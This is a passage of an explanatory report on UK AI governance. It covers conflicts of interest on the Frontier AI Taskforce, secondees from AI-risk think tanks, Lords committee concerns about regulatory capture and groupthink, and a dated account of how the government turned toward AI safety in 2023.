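In October 2023 The Citizens, a non-profit that does journalism on democracy and data, published an investigation of the Taskforce in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It named four people, none of them a think tank secondee:

- Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. His company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million the year before from investors who included two co-founders of DeepMind.
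- Yoshua Bengio, a board member. Mila, the Canadian research institute he founded, had received grants from Google that add up to $10 million since 2016.
- Paul Christiano, a board member who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. DSIT did not reply when asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company.
- David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who was helping to plan the Taskforce's research. He had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

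A government decision can raise or lower the value of shares in a company. A grant to a university researcher or an institute may create loyalty or dependence, but it does not give the researcher a stake in the funder's profits. The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen researchers with a different outlook, which is an objection to the range of views on the Taskforce as much as to anyone's finances.

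The clearest potential conflict of interest was in the Taskforce's announcement. Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation project, ARC Evals, became one of the Taskforce's first partners while he sat on its advisory board. The Taskforce did not say whether he had any part in choosing ARC Evals.

The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in September 2023 that every appointment would comply with DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and that the standard Business Appointment Rules would apply when a term ended. The government added in an October press release that DSIT and the chair, Ian Hogarth, were both responsible for identifying and dealing with his conflicts. DSIT did not reply when The Citizens asked what the policy meant in practice for everyone other than Hogarth.

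The department gave more detail about Hogarth, who had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic. When ministers appointed him in June, DSIT announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. In September Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, wrote to Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, about his interests. Munby replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail. They were "putting in place appropriate mitigations" for each one, and regular checks would follow as the Taskforce's work changed. Her wording suggests that the process was unfinished four months after his appointment.

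The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee was reassured that officials took the matter seriously, and found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. It also recognised that he had lost money by taking the post. However, it complained that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that the safeguards were complete and had published too little about what they were.

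The committee recommended that people in high-profile AI roles publish the types of safeguard that apply to them, and confirm within six months of appointment that these are in place. Under that recommendation, Hogarth's statement would have been due by 18 December 2023. The dated list in UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023) shows the committee was still writing to Munby in October 2024.

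DSIT published some declarations in its 2023 register of interests for ministerial appointees. Clifford later led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The permanent secretary agreed safeguards for that role too, and DSIT released his appointment letter with some personal information removed. The department does not hold a count of the conflicts it identified in his case.

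DSIT has published no declaration of interests for Whittlestone or the GovAI secondees. This is normal for temporary staff below the senior grades and does not suggest that anyone broke a rule. Their main conflict of interest was also obvious, since their employers were trying to influence the department they worked in. But without the secondment agreements, outsiders cannot check whether DSIT kept the secondees away from, for instance, its dealings with their own think tanks.

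### Missing voices

Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said the Taskforce gave most weight to people from industry, many of whom also belonged to the effective altruism movement. She wanted it to start from civil society and the communities that AI systems already affect, and saw talk of existential risk as a dangerous distraction from regulating present harms. Jack Stilgoe, policy co-lead of the publicly funded research programme Responsible AI, was concerned about the Taskforce's diversity and said it would be "really, really bad" if a narrow range of interests captured its agenda.

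A government spokesperson denied that effective altruism had influenced AI policy and said the strategy covered the benefits of AI as well as its risks. The government said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". The spokesperson also pointed to the broad range of views that officials had received on the March 2023 white paper. That consultation was about regulating AI in general, so citing it does not address a complaint about who worked on the Taskforce.

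Emran Mian, then the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, gave a fuller reply that November. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the press had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups that cared about present harms and companies that cared about existential risk. Civil society organisations had attended the summit, and the government had published their names. Officials had held events and discussions beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. But the first two are learned academies and techUK is a trade association, so they could not supply the voices Aitken found missing.

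At the same hearing, Clifford denied that the summit had ignored social harm. One of the government's presentations showed that a language model gave less ambitious advice when a user appeared to be working class. So the organisers did discuss bias, although the closed-door format makes it hard to judge how much the topic mattered there.

The Taskforce's first advisory board supports the critics' description. Its seven members were three senior national security officials, two AI researchers, Clifford, and a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. None came from a campaign group, a trade union, CLTR or GovAI. The two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project were a partial exception, but they were not on the board.

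Meanwhile the government disbanded two older advisory bodies. The AI Council, which had promoted the use of AI in business and society, closed in July 2023, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed in September. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the Lords committee that the government had done this because it needed to be agile, and that it had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

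#### The Lords committee on capture and groupthink

The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It described two main routes: companies can lobby, or officials who lack technical knowledge can come to depend on a few private sector experts to write policy and standards. Groupthink could have a similar effect if one intellectual viewpoint becomes dominant and nobody challenges it systematically.

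The committee was mainly concerned about private companies and did not single out AI risk think tanks. But it reported worries that views focused on catastrophe, often from people who had built the models, were dominating the safety debate. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The committee agreed that ministers' attention had shifted too far towards a narrow idea of safety, and it considered warnings about existential risk exaggerated.

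But the committee also wanted compulsory safety tests for the most dangerous models and called it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. CLTR and GovAI staff had argued for binding rules in July 2023. Because the committee reached a similar conclusion while rejecting much of their reasoning about extinction, support for such rules is poor evidence that the think tanks have captured somebody.

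To guard against groupthink, the committee proposed that DSIT and regulators should:

- measure how new policies and standards affect competition;
- appoint people to argue against a policy before it is settled, a practice known as red teaming;
- train officials to understand the technology better;
- publish draft technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

The committee also asked for ethicists and social scientists among AISI's advisers. Camrose had offered no stronger safeguards when members questioned him during the inquiry. The government published its formal response on 2 May 2024, and Stowell replied to Donelan the same day. Computer Weekly reported that she criticised the lack of action to protect competition and guard against capture in key public bodies. Donelan wrote back two weeks later, but the committee did not get what it had asked for on this point.

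#### Criticism from AlgorithmWatch

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) renewed the criticism in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking them by multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because the result outweighs any present harm. They add that the calculation looks politically neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, although it gives less weight to rights and justice, which are hard to count.

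Loi and colleagues describe a "general encroachment" of effective altruist ideas, staff and money into politics. Their example of staff is Max Katz, whom a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed in 2022 with US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. For Britain they cite AISI's funding of alignment research, but no secondee. The closest British equivalent would be a secondee whose salary came from a think tank's donors, but neither DSIT nor the think tanks have disclosed who paid the secondees' salaries.

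### Did the moves change policy?

In its March 2023 white paper, the government described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". By November it had held an international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test frontier models. If think tank staff caused this change from inside government, they must have joined before it made those decisions. The table lists the dated events of that year.

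| Date in 2023 | Government decisions and meetings | Think tanks and other outside influences |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Rishi Sunak meets Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Company executives brief officials on AI risk |
| 29 March | White paper on AI regulation; plan for an expert taskforce | Open letter calls for a pause in the largest AI experiments |
| April | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to build British capability | Hogarth warns of "God-like AI" in the Financial Times |
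| May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AI scientists and executives warn publicly of extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit | |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce | Clifford encourages an effective altruism conference to consider secondments that month |
| July and August | AI Council disbanded | Frontier regulation paper; CLTR presents it at No. 10; Whittlestone advises DSIT informally |
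| 7 September | Taskforce takes the name "Frontier AI" and announces its advisers | CLTR is arranging Whittlestone's secondment |
| 26 October to 2 November | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute; the summit takes place | |
| 14 November | | Whittlestone's secondment is in place |

The government decided to hold a safety summit at least two months before the first dated evidence of Whittlestone advising DSIT, so her secondment cannot have caused that decision. But CLTR's contacts came before the September renaming and before the government settled the details of the summit and the institute, so they could have affected both.

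The timing is less clear for GovAI's secondees. They worked at DSIT at some point between January 2023 and March 2024, so one of them could have been there in the spring, when the government changed direction. Their start dates would show whether any were.

#### Other explanations for the change

Company executives had the earliest direct access to ministers and officials. *The silent coup*, a long New Statesman investigation (Dunn, April 2026), reports that Henry de Zoete, then in Downing Street, learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged the same briefing for the British government. Altman later played Sunak, then Prime Minister, a convincing fake of Sunak's own voice. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also briefed a Cabinet Office minister, soon after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Dunn relies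 largely on unnamed officials recalling events three years later, but the order of events fits this account, since de Zoete's Oxford fellowship came later.

The public letters may also have prompted the summit. After the second letter, at the end of May, Sunak said he was looking "very carefully" at the risk of extinction, and he announced the summit about a week later. According to a commentary on the legal blog Inforrm, claims of an existential threat had "jolted" him into action. The timing suggests that the letters played a part but does not prove it, since officials may already have been planning the summit.

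The government appointed Hogarth 11 days after announcing the summit, so his work as chair cannot explain the decision to hold it, though his newspaper article in April might have contributed. As chair he had more effect on the Taskforce itself, which ministers had created partly to build British AI. After he arrived it concentrated on safety, and by November other teams in DSIT had taken over the work on adoption and British capability.

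Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* for the Institute for Government, suggested that Sunak also had motives of his own. With perhaps less than a year left in office, he might have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy and a distraction from trouble at home. But Gill thought Sunak should be "taken at his word" that the subject mattered, since a summit was unlikely to win many votes.

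The official explanation was the pace of the technology. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times as much investment. That would mean spending $600 million to $6 billion on a system whose abilities its makers could not predict. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, gave a similar account from the think tanks' side. His field had petitioned the government for years, and he was not sure it had become any better at doing so. He thought the world had "gotten worse".

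Belfield's remark is also a reminder that think tanks can influence a government without placing anyone in it. Years of reports and private advice may have prepared ministers to take the companies' warnings seriously. The order of events can't rule that out, but it would not support the case against secondments, which needs evidence about the influence of the people seconded.

The change was smaller than some critics suggested. Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Lords committee that the work had stayed balanced while the public language changed. The committee found several programmes that supported her claim, including university research funding and a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI. But the Taskforce and its successor had £100 million over two years, so funding had shifted too. Sunak still began his 26 October speech with AI's opportunities, and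 announced £2.5 billion for computing power alongside the new institute.

#### The limits of influence

The emphasis changed again under Keir Starmer's government. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, addressed the cabinet in November 2024. According to Dunn, he had briefed Sunak the year before on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he now presented it as a way to make government more productive. In its June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave £2 billion to its AI Opportunities Action Plan.

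Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes 2025 as a sharp turn away from safety, citing AISI's new name and Britain's refusal to sign that year's Paris summit declaration. She also found that AISI had dropped phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public material. As a human rights lawyer, she regrets the loss of work on discrimination and harm to individuals.

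These losses were mainly in the subjects that concerned Aitken. AISI kept the work closest to the think tanks' concerns, so its renaming is weak evidence that the think tanks had lost influence. The lack of a frontier AI bill is better evidence, because binding duties on developers were among their main requests.

### Hires by AI companies

By 2026 critics were paying more attention to people who moved between government and AI companies. Dunn counted £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, most of them awarded since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. The former Chancellor George Osborne had joined OpenAI. Among think tanks, Dunn discusses the Tony Blair Institute most. It gets most of its money from Larry Ellison's foundation and wants the state to adopt AI quickly, which is a different agenda from that of CLTR or GovAI.

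Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' letter of advice to him, *Business appointment application* (2025), is dated September 2025, about 14 months after he left office. In 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for fair treatment of workers as AI spreads, criticised the move in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He argued that British start-ups would now have to compete for public contracts against someone with the phone number of every politician and official who mattered.

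Clifford first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the public agency that funds high-risk research, and to keep out of decisions involving Anthropic. After criticism, he said he would step down so that his new job did not become a distraction, but would remain as interim chair for six months. He also said nobody had asked him to resign. Darling also objected to the interim period, because ARIA's chair sees confidential information about companies Anthropic might want to buy. He called for a compulsory waiting period before people who have made policy can join companies it affects.

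An AI company can profit directly from a former official's contacts, through contracts or lighter regulation. A think tank sells nothing to the government and gains influence instead, though that influence may still suit a donor with investments in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic can also offer pay and prestige that a think tank with a few dozen staff cannot match. Darling's case for a waiting period is therefore stronger for companies than for CLTR, although the current Rules already cover both.

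Staff have also moved in the other direction. DSIT's secondees from the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and Faculty were senior, whereas Whittlestone was a part-time adviser.

### The case for outside staff

Several of the critics' own findings support hiring outsiders. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined Downing Street in 2020, told Dunn that technical expertise there was very often completely absent. When he warned a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could carry someone else's politics, one response was "What's AI?" Dunn concludes that a government that doesn't understand the technology is easy to lobby. The Lords committee also listed this lack of understanding among the causes of regulatory capture.

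Whittlestone's reply to Kemp was essentially that officials who cannot judge a company's claims need someone else to do it, and that independent analysts are one option. This works best if the analysts have no close ties to the companies and do not all come from one intellectual circle. Critics doubted that either condition was met.

Defenders also point to what AISI has achieved. In July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year. They credited it with bringing together more than 100 experts to write an international report on AI safety, and said that an industry that checks AI systems, with more than 12,500 jobs, had grown up around it. Luke Cavanaugh was then a summer fellow at GovAI, one of the think tanks in question. The article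 defends AISI as a whole, and most of AISI's known staff came from outside the think tanks, so its record only indirectly supports think tank secondments.

The Lords committee's support carries more weight, because its members were otherwise critical of the government's focus on safety. They wanted more secondments from industry, academia and civil society, arguing that a good balance on AI policy needs "a diverse set of skills and people". This would include organisations such as CLTR and groups with quite different concerns. The committee's condition was that its proposed safeguards against capture and conflicts of interest should apply. DSIT has not published any such safeguards for a secondee from an AI risk think tank.
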